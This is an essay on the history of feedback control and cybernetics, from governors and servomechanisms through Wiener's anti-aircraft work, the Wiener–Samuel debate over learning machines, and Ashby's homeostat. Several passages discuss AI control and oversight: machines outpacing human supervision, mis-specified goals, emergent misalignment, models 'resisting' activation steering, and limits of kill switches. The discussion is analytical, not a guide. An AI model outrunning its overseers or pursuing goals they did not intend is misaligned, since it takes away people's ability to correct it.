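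This does not require machines with wills. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes Winner's central question, which is "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?". He asked whether an advanced society has technical requirements that its leaders must meet, whoever they are. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which, as Mars Hill Audio summarises it, people adjust their ends to suit the available means. The equivalent in control engineering is a reservoir keeper who cannot hold the water at the mark and so repaints the mark at the current water level, which reduces the error to zero without giving the keeper any control over the water.

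Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, thought the idea of runaway technology was a political dead end. "Men may be captives," he wrote, "but only of other men." Talk of runaway weapons draws attention away from the people who order them. Winner himself gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse, but finds it telling that so many people in Europe and America accepted it.

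Melman's objection helps explain a surprising claim in Mindell's history, that the fear of technology out of control was a response to the spread of control technology. A control system gives control of a machine only to the people who operate it. During and after the Second World War, engineers joined radar, computers and weapons into networks that a few people could run from a central point. Everyone else may feel as powerless over such machines as over machines that nobody controls. Mindell thinks this feeling of powerlessness lay behind the critiques of Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse.

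Mindell's detailed history ends in 1945, so he offers this as an interpretation of later critics he has not studied closely. Shalizi dates the fear to about the end of the nineteenth century, when people invented systematic research and development and began to direct technical change on purpose. Butler wrote in 1863, which fits neither account well. He fits Mindell's claim a little better, because self-regulating machines were already common by then and self-regulation was what worried him.

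### The same pictures in writing about AI

All four metaphors now appear in writing about AI. In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto and colleagues asked whether a person could bring a language model to any chosen state by picking the right prompts. They concluded that this is possible under their definitions, and noted that an adversary could do the same.

The corrigible system is the closest analogue to the servomechanism, but in Christiano's version the system should also help its overseers find mistakes, which a servo cannot do. Farcot's motor, for example, had no way to tell a helmsman that he had misread the chart.

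"AI governance" usually means making rules for the companies that build AI. The governor here is a legislature or a regulator, and is only loosely related to a part that senses an engine's speed. Haigh (2003), reviewing *Between Human and Machine*, the book that grew out of Mindell's thesis, remarks that attempts to apply cybernetics beyond engineering "worked largely as metaphor". A comparison with feedback control needs at least a sensor, a set point and an actuator to be more than a metaphor.

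A 2025 essay likens self-improving AI to a spacecraft correcting its course. The comparison has the right parts of a feedback loop in principle, but a spacecraft's crew know their destination before launch and have instruments that can measure how far off course they are. Developers of a self-improving AI would have to agree on a destination and find a way to measure how far the AI is from it.

"Activation steering", the technique that made some models restart their answers in the 2026 study, is usually less like steering a ship than its name suggests. The study calls the restarts "resistance", a word that fits taming a horse better than steering a ship. In the simplest form of the technique, the researcher adds a fixed change to the model's activations without measuring the result to adjust the next one, whereas a helmsman keeps correcting the rudder as the ship responds.

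## Purpose explained as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that some servomechanisms have purposes in the same sense as animals do. A ship's steering engine is a servomechanism that follows the helmsman's command, but people would not normally say that it wants to go anywhere. Engineers had had a theory of servomechanisms for less than ten years when the paper appeared. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow an engineer who worked with Wiener on anti-aircraft guns.

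### Hazen's servomechanism

In the early 1930s engineers at MIT were building differential analysers, machines that solved equations by turning shafts and wheels. The wheels that did the calculating were too weak to drive the rest of the machine, so another device had to copy their motion with more force. Vannevar Bush, MIT's vice-president, suggested a faster servomechanism, and Harold Hazen and his colleagues developed it. Science News (1933) reported that it finished each correction within a twentieth of a second and stopped at its mark, whereas some other "robots" kept overshooting and undershooting theirs.

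Hazen published a theory of servomechanisms in 1934. *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms* (Bennett, 1984) ranks it with the papers of Maxwell, Routh and Nyquist for its influence on control engineering. Hazen described a servomechanism by its time constant, which measures how quickly it responds, and its damping factor, which measures how strongly it suppresses swings. He gave no stability analysis, although Nyquist's test had been in print for two years and Bissell thinks Hazen knew of it. Like almost everyone else, he seems to have missed how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier.

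A simple equation shows why this matters. Let e be the error, J the inertia of the motor and its load, f the drag, and K the turning force per unit of error. If the motor responds instantly, then

J d²e/dt² + f de/dt + Ke = 0

The damping factor is f/(2√(JK)). At a value of 1 the error dies away without overshooting, and at 0.2 each swing past the mark is 53 per cent as large as the one before. Raising the gain K lowers the damping factor but never brings it to zero, so the swings always shrink. If the motor's force instead lags behind the error with a time constant T, Hurwitz's test sets a limit:

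K < f/T + f²/J

With J and f equal to 1 and a lag of 0.1, the loop becomes unstable once K passes 11. If a designer leaves out the lag, the loop appears stable however large K is.

Albert Hall applied Nyquist's test to servomechanisms in his 1943 doctoral thesis at MIT, which was at first confidential. British engineers working on gun control at Metropolitan-Vickers appear not to have known of the test until well into the 1940s.

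### Aiming at an aircraft

An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres while a shell spends 20 seconds in the air. An anti-aircraft crew therefore had to track the aircraft, measure its range, predict where it would be when the shell arrived, and turn a heavy gun to that point. By Bissell's count, one system for doing this could need up to 14 operators.

In 1940 Bush founded the National Defense Research Committee, which had a section for fire control, the aiming of guns. Its supervisors came from the Navy, Bell Labs, Sperry's company and MIT. According to Mindell, each group had developed its own idea of a "system" before the war, and these ideas now clashed and merged.

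*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) recounts that Wiener wrote to Bush in September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, to offer his services. He and Bigelow took on the problem of predicting an aircraft's path. A gunner who assumes that an aircraft will fly straight will miss if the pilot dodges. But a heavy aircraft can turn only so sharply, and its pilot has habits in correcting its course. Wiener and Bigelow treated the pilot as a servomechanism. They soon treated the gunner the same way, since he keeps his sight on the target by correcting the gap between them. The same mathematics could then describe both men and their machines.

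Their predictor was to use the statistics of past flight paths. Suppose an aircraft wanders to either side of a straight course, and let ρ be the correlation between its sideways position now and its sideways position when the shell arrives. The best linear forecast from the present position is ρ times that position. The typical error is √(1 − ρ²) times that of a gunner who aims at the straight course. If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds, then ρ is 0.82 for a shell that takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the forecast cuts the error by 43 per cent. For a shell that takes 20 seconds, ρ is 0.14 and the improvement is less than 1 per cent. Wiener's theory also covered more complicated wandering, and gave the weight for each moment of the recorded path.

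Haigh reports Mindell's finding that the device was far too complicated to be useful during the war, and that the committee dropped it for simpler methods that worked as well. Later engineers built on its mathematics.

### Behaviour corrected by error

Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor, although it failed, led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. This offered a way around an old difficulty about purpose, or teleology. If a cat runs left to catch a mouse, the catch seems to explain the running, even though it has not happened and may never happen. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the behaviour, so no future event has to cause it.

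Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study animals and machines in the same way, by what goes in and what comes out, leaving aside what they are made of. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal. By a goal they meant an end state in which the thing has come into "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Behaviour is teleological, in their restricted sense, if the remaining distance from the goal controls it as it goes along. They gave examples of each kind:

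| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Orderly, but with no goal | a clock |
| Directed at a goal, but not corrected on the way | a snake striking at a frog |
| Corrected on the way, without prediction | an amoeba following a source |
| Corrected on the way, with prediction | a cat running to where the mouse will be |

The snake's strike is hard to reconcile with their claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" loosely here. The snake needs some signal from the frog to start the strike, even if the strike is too fast for any later signal to alter it. Similarly, no signal can alter the path of an anti-aircraft shell once it has left the gun.

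Their best evidence that people work this way came from patients with purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Wiener and Bigelow knew that a machine with badly damped feedback hunts, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any patient's hand did the same when reaching for a pencil. He at once named purpose tremor. A patient with this tremor seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

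From this resemblance, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The tremor does look like a failure of the feedback loop, since it appears only when the patient is using the loop. But Jenkin's governor oscillated when its brake was too strong or its liquid too thin, and an observer could not have told which by watching the shaft. A physician likewise cannot tell from growing swings whether the injury has raised the gain, lengthened the delay or removed the damping. Wiener later described the paper as setting out a programme for experiments.

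### A thermostat, a torpedo and a missing pin

Philosophers had already tried similar ideas. Nahas traces them to Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry at Harvard, whose seminars Wiener attended as a student. In 1915 Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side, each controlling the fin on the opposite side. With one spot and one fin it can only turn in a circle, but with two of each it swims towards the light. Two years later Perry asked whether a thermostat has a purpose.

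By the 1943 definition, a thermostat has a purpose, because the gap between the measured temperature and the set point controls the heating. What that purpose is is harder to say. If a householder puts a lamp under the thermostat, the room gets cold while the thermostat's sensor stays at 20 degrees. Judged purely by its behaviour, the thermostat is successfully keeping its sensor at 20 degrees. Only someone who knows why the householder bought it can call this a failure. Perry was inclined not to use the word "purpose" for such devices. He thought it belonged to an animal that tries several actions and keeps the one that works, because only then has the animal adopted a means to an end.

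"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. It contrasts this with a gun, which can be fired at random, so any goal belongs to the person shooting. A torpedo that follows the sound of a ship's propellers corrects its own course when the ship turns. But if the ship tows a louder noisemaker, the torpedo will hit that instead of the ship its crew wanted to sink, even though its feedback is working correctly. The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out, and the decoy shows that a machine can do one without the other.

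A third case, also Perry's, is a person hunting for a pin in a room that contains no pin. The hunt is obviously purposeful, but there is no object to reach and no signal from it to reduce the error. Cornelis Drebbel's attempt to make gold raises the same problem. His furnace could correct its own heat, but there was no signal from the gold he hoped to make with it.

Perry answered that the searcher's behaviour fits a hypothetical pin, as a key may fit a lock that nobody has made. A defender of the feedback theory can similarly say that the searcher carries a description of a pin and compares each thing she finds with it, so there is a real error even if there is no pin. This seems right, but it is a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, because the description is inside the searcher and their method does not cover what is inside her.

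### Taylor's roulette wheel

*Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) criticised the definitions one by one. Taylor objected that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a rock behaves whenever something moves past it. A roulette wheel and a clock had been given as examples of machines without purposes, but he argued that the definition of a goal could make both purposeful. A wheel with a hidden weight always comes to rest in the same place, and a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite correlation in time with another event. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on people's purposes.

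In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They conceded his point about the weighted roulette wheel. According to Nahas, their revised scheme allows for passive purposeful behaviour and includes both the wheel and the compass needle. They defended their method, however, insisting that purpose must be recognisable from the act itself, without speculation about the structure of the thing that acts.

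If someone pushes the clock's hands to one o'clock, they stay there, so midnight was never its goal. The weighted wheel is a harder case because it returns after a push. But so does a pendulum, and if the wheel counts as purposeful, so does everything else at a stable equilibrium. A thermostat differs from a pendulum in having a sensor whose reading controls a separate supply of energy, but an observer has to look inside the thermostat to discover this.

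The problem may therefore be the ban on looking inside the system more than feedback itself. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, notes that Taylor and other critics mainly attacked these "black box" assumptions. Falk, in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, later defended negative feedback as an account of purpose and argued that evolution explains how natural feedback systems arise. If so, an animal's feedback loops, unlike a torpedo's, do not need a designer to give them their goals. Falk denies, however, that evolution itself has any purpose.

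Taylor's own account tied purpose to desire and belief. A person acts purposefully if she wants something and believes, perhaps without thinking about it, that the act will help bring it about. This account easily handles the missing pin, since people can want things that do not exist. It is less useful for finding out whether a particular machine has desires.

### *Cybernetics* and its historians

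Wiener (1948) named the new subject in *Cybernetics* and gave its scope in the subtitle, "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Communication was the main addition to the 1943 argument. A governor, a nerve and a telephone amplifier run on very different kinds of energy, but each passes a signal around a closed path. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the subject, describes energy as "immaterial" and information as what went around the circuit. Wiener also brought in computing, psychology and psychiatry.

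Wiener traced the subject back to Maxwell's *On Governors*. Mindell argues that Wiener deliberately left out more recent predecessors, the engineers at Sperry, Bell Labs and MIT who had worked on feedback between the wars and then for the military. These engineers had their own ideas about people and machines. George Philbrick, a member of the wartime fire-control group, wrote in 1945 that people "track" during every conscious moment, in processes where "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation". In Germany, Hermann Schmidt, who chaired an engineers' committee on control, was lecturing on the subject's relation to economics and the social sciences as early as October 1940.

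The historian Peter Galison puts more emphasis on the war and the kind of enemy Wiener had in mind. In his account, cybernetics was modeled on a hostile pilot so closely joined to his aircraft that the two could be treated as one calculating opponent. The same model was then applied to the gunner, and later to people in general. Galison groups cybernetics with game theory and operations research as "Manichean sciences", built around a struggle with an intelligent adversary.

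Philosophers were already arguing about purposeful machines in 1917, as Perry's thermostat shows, which is a reason not to read too much into the pilot. But Galison's account fits the 1943 paper's treatment of prediction very well. The paper gives prediction a special place in its classification and ranks predictions by difficulty. A cat chasing a mouse has to predict only the mouse's path, but someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Anti-aircraft fire poses the same problem, with a shell and an aircraft. Wiener probably got his techniques from the engineers and his sense of which examples were important from the war.

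Haigh draws a harsher conclusion from Mindell's work. If engineers developed these ideas without Wiener and kept using their own versions afterwards, historians might do better to study cybernetics as "an intellectual marketing tool and cultural phenomenon". That is too harsh on the 1943 paper, which made a claim about purpose definite enough for Taylor to challenge with the example of a roulette wheel. It is a fairer description of some later work in cybernetics.

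### After 1956

In the summer of 1956 a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College to work on what John McCarthy, one of the group, had named "artificial intelligence". McCarthy later said that he chose the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, whose focus on feedback he thought misguided. For the next few decades most programs in the field were symbolic, which means they reasoned by manipulating statements and other symbols according to rules. Pickering contrasts symbolic AI's picture of the brain as an organ of thought with the cybernetic picture of a brain connected to the world through feedback loops.

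The break was less complete than McCarthy wanted. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had both been at Dartmouth, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It found a difference between the current state of a problem and the goal, then looked for an operation that would reduce it. The program was still correcting by the distance from a goal, but it worked on a description of the world. Working with descriptions also solved the problem of the missing pin, because a program can search for a proof of a false statement, and its designers can say exactly what it is searching for, even though no such proof exists.

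Symbolic AI left out a world that keeps moving. A theorem doesn't change while a program works on a proof, so a slow program only delays the answer. When steering a ship, however, a slow correction can make the ship's swings grow, because it keeps turning while the helmsman thinks. Symbolic AI therefore had little use for gain, delay and stability margins, which control engineers continued to study.

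Feedback has since returned to AI in two forms. Developers train a neural network by measuring the error in its output and adjusting the network to reduce it. AI agents also act, observe the result and act again, as when a coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and edits its program. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary. A language model, trained largely by correcting its errors in predicting the next word, can now draft one.

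## Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn

In July 1959 Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, described a program that had learned to play checkers better than he could. Norbert Wiener took it as a warning, and in a lecture that December he argued that such machines had already partly escaped their makers' control. The journal *Science* printed the lecture in May 1960 and Samuel's rebuttal in September.

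Governors and autopilots keep the control rule their builders gave them. Samuel's program repeatedly changed its own, which led Wiener and Samuel to disagree about whether people can still control a machine that has learned something they did not teach it.

### How the program learned

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. As Samuel (1959) explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, the score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and set their weights itself.

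At each turn, the program compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with a new score based on looking several moves ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier score had been too low, and the features in that position's favour needed more weight. If the new score was lower, they needed less. The program kept a running record of how strongly each feature correlated with these errors and used it to set the weights. A feature whose correlation was three times another's got eight times its weight.

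The program practiced by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to escape a dead end. In one series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 features.

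This was a feedback loop, and it oscillated at first because the program compared each new score with an old one calculated from weights it had since changed. Samuel likened the oscillation to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed it by having the program recalculate the old score whenever the weights changed.

Samuel did not let the program change the term for having more pieces than the opponent. He fixed its sign himself because it defined the task. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

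Samuel found that his checkers program could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. This was a modest standard, since he was no expert. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much better version still could not outplay the masters.

### Too late to stop the machine

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacks the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. His main argument has four steps:

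1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but they may not manage it before the machine has finished.
3. Correcting a machine is a feedback action. It takes timely information about where the machine is heading, as well as some means of changing its course.
4. People can therefore lose effective control of a machine that they are perfectly able to switch off.

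Wiener's first case is a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs a second and a half to react covers 45 metres before touching the brake. If the wall is 40 metres away, the car hits it before the driver brakes, so better brakes would not help.

The second is a patient with locomotor ataxia. His muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. He has lost the sensor in his feedback loop, whereas the patient with purpose tremor in the 1943 paper had a loop that worked badly. Wiener argues that ataxia can disable a person as thoroughly as paralysis, but an off switch protects only against paralysis.

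In the third case, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns only after six months that he should have stopped. If the factory makes 4,000 bottles a day more than anyone will buy, he has over 700,000 unsold bottles by then. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to follow, and the owner could have stopped the line on any morning, but he learned too late that he needed to.

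An obvious objection is that Watt's governor also acts without waiting for anyone's approval, and few people would call that a loss of control. Engineers can accept this because they can work out beforehand what a governor will do, at least within the limits of their equations, so they don't need to understand each action in time to intervene.

Learning weakens that substitute. Samuel knew the rule his program used to change its weights, but not which weights it would arrive at. Wiener thought that this kind of programming deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of many of the steps a machine takes to reach its conclusions.

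Wiener also thought that the trouble arises between any two controllers that work on very different time scales, no matter which is faster. His example of a human as the faster controller was a scientist, who has to judge whether science is serving human ends although its effects may take 50 years to appear.

### Getting what you asked for

Wiener's second argument is about the goal a machine is given. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a visitor from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and offers him £200 in consolation. Wiener expected machines to carry out their instructions as literally as the talisman granted the wish. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country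 wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive.

He had already made this point in 1949, in an essay that the *New York Times* asked for but never printed. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted the Computerized World* quotes his prediction that machines "will do what we ask them to do", even when we should have asked for something else. The essay stayed in the MIT archives until an independent scholar found it in 2012, according to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*.

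Wiener joined the two arguments in the best-known sentence of the 1960 article. If we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, he wrote, we must be sure that the goal we gave it is "the purpose which we really desire".

The factory would ruin its owner only if he gave it the wrong goal and also got his information late. If he saw the sales figures every evening, a foolish goal would lose him only a few days' bottles. He would not need to watch the factory if he had programmed it to make exactly as many bottles as he could sell.

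In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener explained why people usually avoid harm from imperfect goals. They work towards a wish in stages and compare each stage with what they expected, so "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle for taking over.

Wiener was doubtful about failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A designer can arrange for a faulty pump to empty itself rather than explode, but only after recognising that it might explode.

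### The clever slave

Wiener's third argument is that people want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master. He thought that as machines became more capable, the rule of machines that Samuel Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

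This argument has a gap when applied to machines. The Greek had wishes before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence only helped him to get what he wanted. A machine with no wishes could be as clever as the Greek and have nothing to gain by dominating anyone.

A weaker version of the argument does not require the slave to have wishes of his own. The Roman keeps a philosopher to judge things he cannot judge himself, so on those things he has to accept the slave's advice or do without it. A master in that position has handed over part of the decision, even if the slave is perfectly loyal.

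Wiener wavered about how independent machines could be. In a passage of the 1949 essay that Vice printed, he says that each degree of independence we give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". A year later, in a passage that *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes, he called machines "helpless by themselves" and worried more about people who would use them to control everyone else. In 1952 he wrote that machines had no independent will and were dangerous because they embodied human stupidity.

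### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered that "a machine is not a genie". He argued that it does not work by magic and has no will. Except when it malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage. The version in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's. The programmer either specified them in advance or wrote the rules by which the machine derived them from the specified ones. Anyone who disagrees, he wrote, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

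Samuel explained his position more fully in the *Fortune* magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He said the program beat him without using any technique unknown to people, because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules one day and even to design more powerful machines, a possibility on which I. J. Good based a famous argument in 1965. But Samuel thought people would stay in control, because they would first have to show the machines how to do these things, which would require people to understand still more themselves.

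Samuel's reply is strongest against Wiener's comparison of the machine to a clever slave. If a machine has no will, it cannot resent its master or scheme against him, and Wiener gave no reason to think that intelligence would bring a will. The choice Samuel poses between magic and mechanism is less convincing. Wiener had argued since 1943 that the same account of purpose fits animals and some machines, and Burck reports that Newell and Simon, who wrote the General Problem Solver, believed that people are no more and no less determinate than computers.

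Samuel's reply does not counter the second argument, because it comes close to agreeing with it. If a machine's intentions are the ones its programmer specified, a programmer who specifies the wrong intentions will get a machine that has them. Samuel's own example of give-away checkers shows that a single reversed sign can cause this.

Wiener never mentions a will when he argues that human supervision is too slow. Samuel accepts the first step of that argument, since he gives speed as a reason why the program won. His remark that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in could count only against the second step, and only if putting something into a machine meant knowing what would come out.

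Checkers shows that knowing the rules of a system does not mean knowing everything that follows from them. The rules are short, and together with the opening position they determine which moves are best. Yet Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. Wiener made the same point in *God and Golem*. He granted that Samuel had, in one sense, built the program's cleverness into it, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have been able to beat it easily.

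The sources disagree about how that contest ended. Wiener says that Samuel took some instruction, practised, and began to win again. Burck, writing a year or so later, says that the machine consistently beat Samuel. If Wiener is right, the recovery supports Samuel's side, because it shows that a person can catch up with a machine. But Samuel lost only games of checkers in the meantime, whereas Wiener was worried about nuclear war, in which nobody would get a second chance.

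Samuel's 1959 paper gives a more practical answer to the problem of supervision. He could freeze the learning at any time and compare the program's choices with those of checkers masters in recorded games. If the learning had gone wrong, he could return the program to an earlier state. Developers still control models by testing them and going back to earlier versions. These methods depend on having a standard to test against and on finding the fault before it does lasting harm.

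Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on Wiener's 1952 paper, Samuel (1981) praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession" of Wiener's later years, when he thought Wiener's fears were "largely unjustified". The contrast is weak, because Wiener was already writing about defiant machines in his 1949 essay. Samuel almost certainly didn't know this, since the essay was still in the archives.

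### The exchange since 1960

Later writers have mostly focused on the sentence about purpose. Stuart Russell quotes it in *Human Compatible* (2019) as an early warning about machines that pursue badly chosen objectives. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to accept correction. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) reads the sentence as a description of what AI ethicists now call the value alignment problem. Both readings are fair, but they give less weight to Wiener's condition that nobody can intervene in time.

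Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, sides with Samuel and says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is largely right for the machines of Wiener's century. His chess-playing friends expected a machine of master strength within 10 to 25 years, and the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997. But the supervision argument concerns what will happen if machines outpace the people watching them. Those decades are weak evidence against it, because most machines were then too simple to do so.

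Systems that learn have since settled part of the dispute, mostly in Wiener's favour. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned, by playing itself, to beat one of the strongest chess programs then available. Unlike Samuel, AlphaZero's developers did not give their program a list of features to look for. They still chose its goal, which supports part of Samuel's argument.

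The emergent misalignment experiments are harder for Samuel to explain. Nobody specified the models' wider misbehaviour in advance, and nobody could have derived it by reading the training rule. One can still say that the insecure code in the training data put the misbehaviour into the models, but Samuel's principle then holds only in a sense that gives the programmer no control.

His claim about understanding has held up less well. He told *Fortune* that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require more understanding than the intelligence it is to simulate. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that the parts would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The correct total is about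 $10.5 billion, using the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each.

Today's language models are neural networks, the approach that Samuel set aside in 1959 because the networks of the time were too small to be practical. They do not refute his odds, because they are not copies of the brain. But they show that people can build a capable machine by understanding how to train it, even if they understand much less about how it works.

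Whether such a machine could have a will is still an open question, but the argument about supervision doesn't depend on the answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes an argument about AI agents much like Wiener's. People struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when many of them interact. A kill switch or a rollback may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

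*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system erodes the skills that supervision needs, so people are least prepared for the rare emergencies in which those skills matter most. Wiener's driver did not have this problem, which is like a driver's reactions getting slower the longer the car drives itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. Wiener's ataxia patient has a means of changing the outcome but lacks usable evidence. The paper recommends limiting what an AI system can do without further authorisation, rather than having people review every action. This reduces the harm the system can do before anyone reacts. Such limits also make agents less useful to companies, which, as *Regulating AI Agents* points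 out, use them largely because they can work without waiting for people.

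## Machines that adjust their own controls

Eleven years before Samuel described his checkers program, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own connections until it became stable. Ashby wanted to explain how animals learn. A kitten may walk almost into the first fire it meets, but later it sits where it is warm and does not get burnt. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) argued that a purely mechanical process could produce this change, and he used the homeostat to test the idea.

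### The homeostat

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit put out a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre, and this current fed coils that pushed the other three magnets. Each connection had a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these settings, a magnet that Ashby pushed aside came back to the centre, but with others all four magnets swung outwards faster and faster.

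Ashby gave each unit a switch with 25 positions and took the settings from a table of random numbers, whereas the designer of an ordinary controller would have looked for a good combination. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back inside the limit. Four such switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

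Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable. It has two feedback loops. The first runs continuously between the magnets. The second changes the first loop's settings, but only when a variable leaves its permitted range. It keeps replacing the settings, without working out which would be better, until the variable stays in range.

One of Ashby's runs used three units in a ring. The switch controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, an operator controlled the effect of 2 on 3, and the effect of 3 on 1 was permanently reversed.

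| Stage | 1 moves 2 | 2 moves 3 | 3 moves 1 | Feedback around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the same way | the same way | the opposite way | negative |
| Operator reverses 2 to 3 | the same way | the opposite way | the opposite way | positive |
| Switch has stepped | the opposite way | the opposite way | the opposite way | negative |

The operator pushed magnet 1 down. Magnets 2 and 3 followed it down, and 3 pushed 1 back up. Then the operator reversed the connection from 2 to 3. Now when 1 moved down, 3 moved up and pushed 1 further down, until the magnets moved past the limit. The switch stepped until the ring was stable again. When the operator pushed magnet 1 down once more, 2 moved up, 3 moved down, and 1 came back. The switch had cancelled the operator's change by reversing a different connection, although nothing in the machine could detect which connection the operator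 had reversed.

Ashby compared this with an autopilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons backwards makes every roll worse until the aeroplane crashes. An ultrastable one would change its settings, so Ashby thought an engineer could "safely" connect it at random. That seems optimistic, because in another run the homeostat went through three unstable settings before it reached a stable one. At two or three seconds each, an aeroplane would have spent six to nine seconds rolling the wrong way.

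### What the search costs

The bigger problem is how long a random search takes. Ashby supposed that one setting in ten is stable in any given environment, and that the machine needs a second on average to find one. Only one setting in a thousand would then be stable in three independent environments, and finding one would take 100 seconds on average. Finding one that is stable in twenty would take about 3.2 billion centuries.

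Adding units also makes a randomly connected machine less likely to be stable. A single unit whose effect on itself is random has an even chance of being stable. For two units with random connections, the chance is one in four. Ashby applied Hurwitz's test to larger grids of random numbers, and the results suggested that a large system put together at random is very unlikely to be stable. *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, by Battle, reports simulations in which the machine took longer to settle with more units and less time when the units had fewer connections.

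Ashby's remedy was to loosen the connections. If twenty separate parts each had to cope with one environment, they would need about 20 seconds in all, even working one after another. They would also keep their earlier adaptations, whereas a fully connected homeostat that has adapted to a second environment has to start again when it returns to the first. But this works only if the parts are really separate. Ashby illustrated what happens when they are not with a learner driver who can just about keep the car straight, but steers towards the pavement when trying to change gear.

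The homeostat also keeps any setting that holds the magnets within 45 degrees, even if the setting has other faults. Ashby once joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached settings that kept it stable. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

If the limits are in the wrong place, the machine may seek the wrong goal or do nothing while it is in danger. Ashby compared this to a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and whose mother had found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. The switch has a chance to act when danger builds gradually, but sudden danger may give no warning. Ashby pointed out that if a harmless-looking position of the magnets released a powerful spring, the homeostat would move straight into that position.

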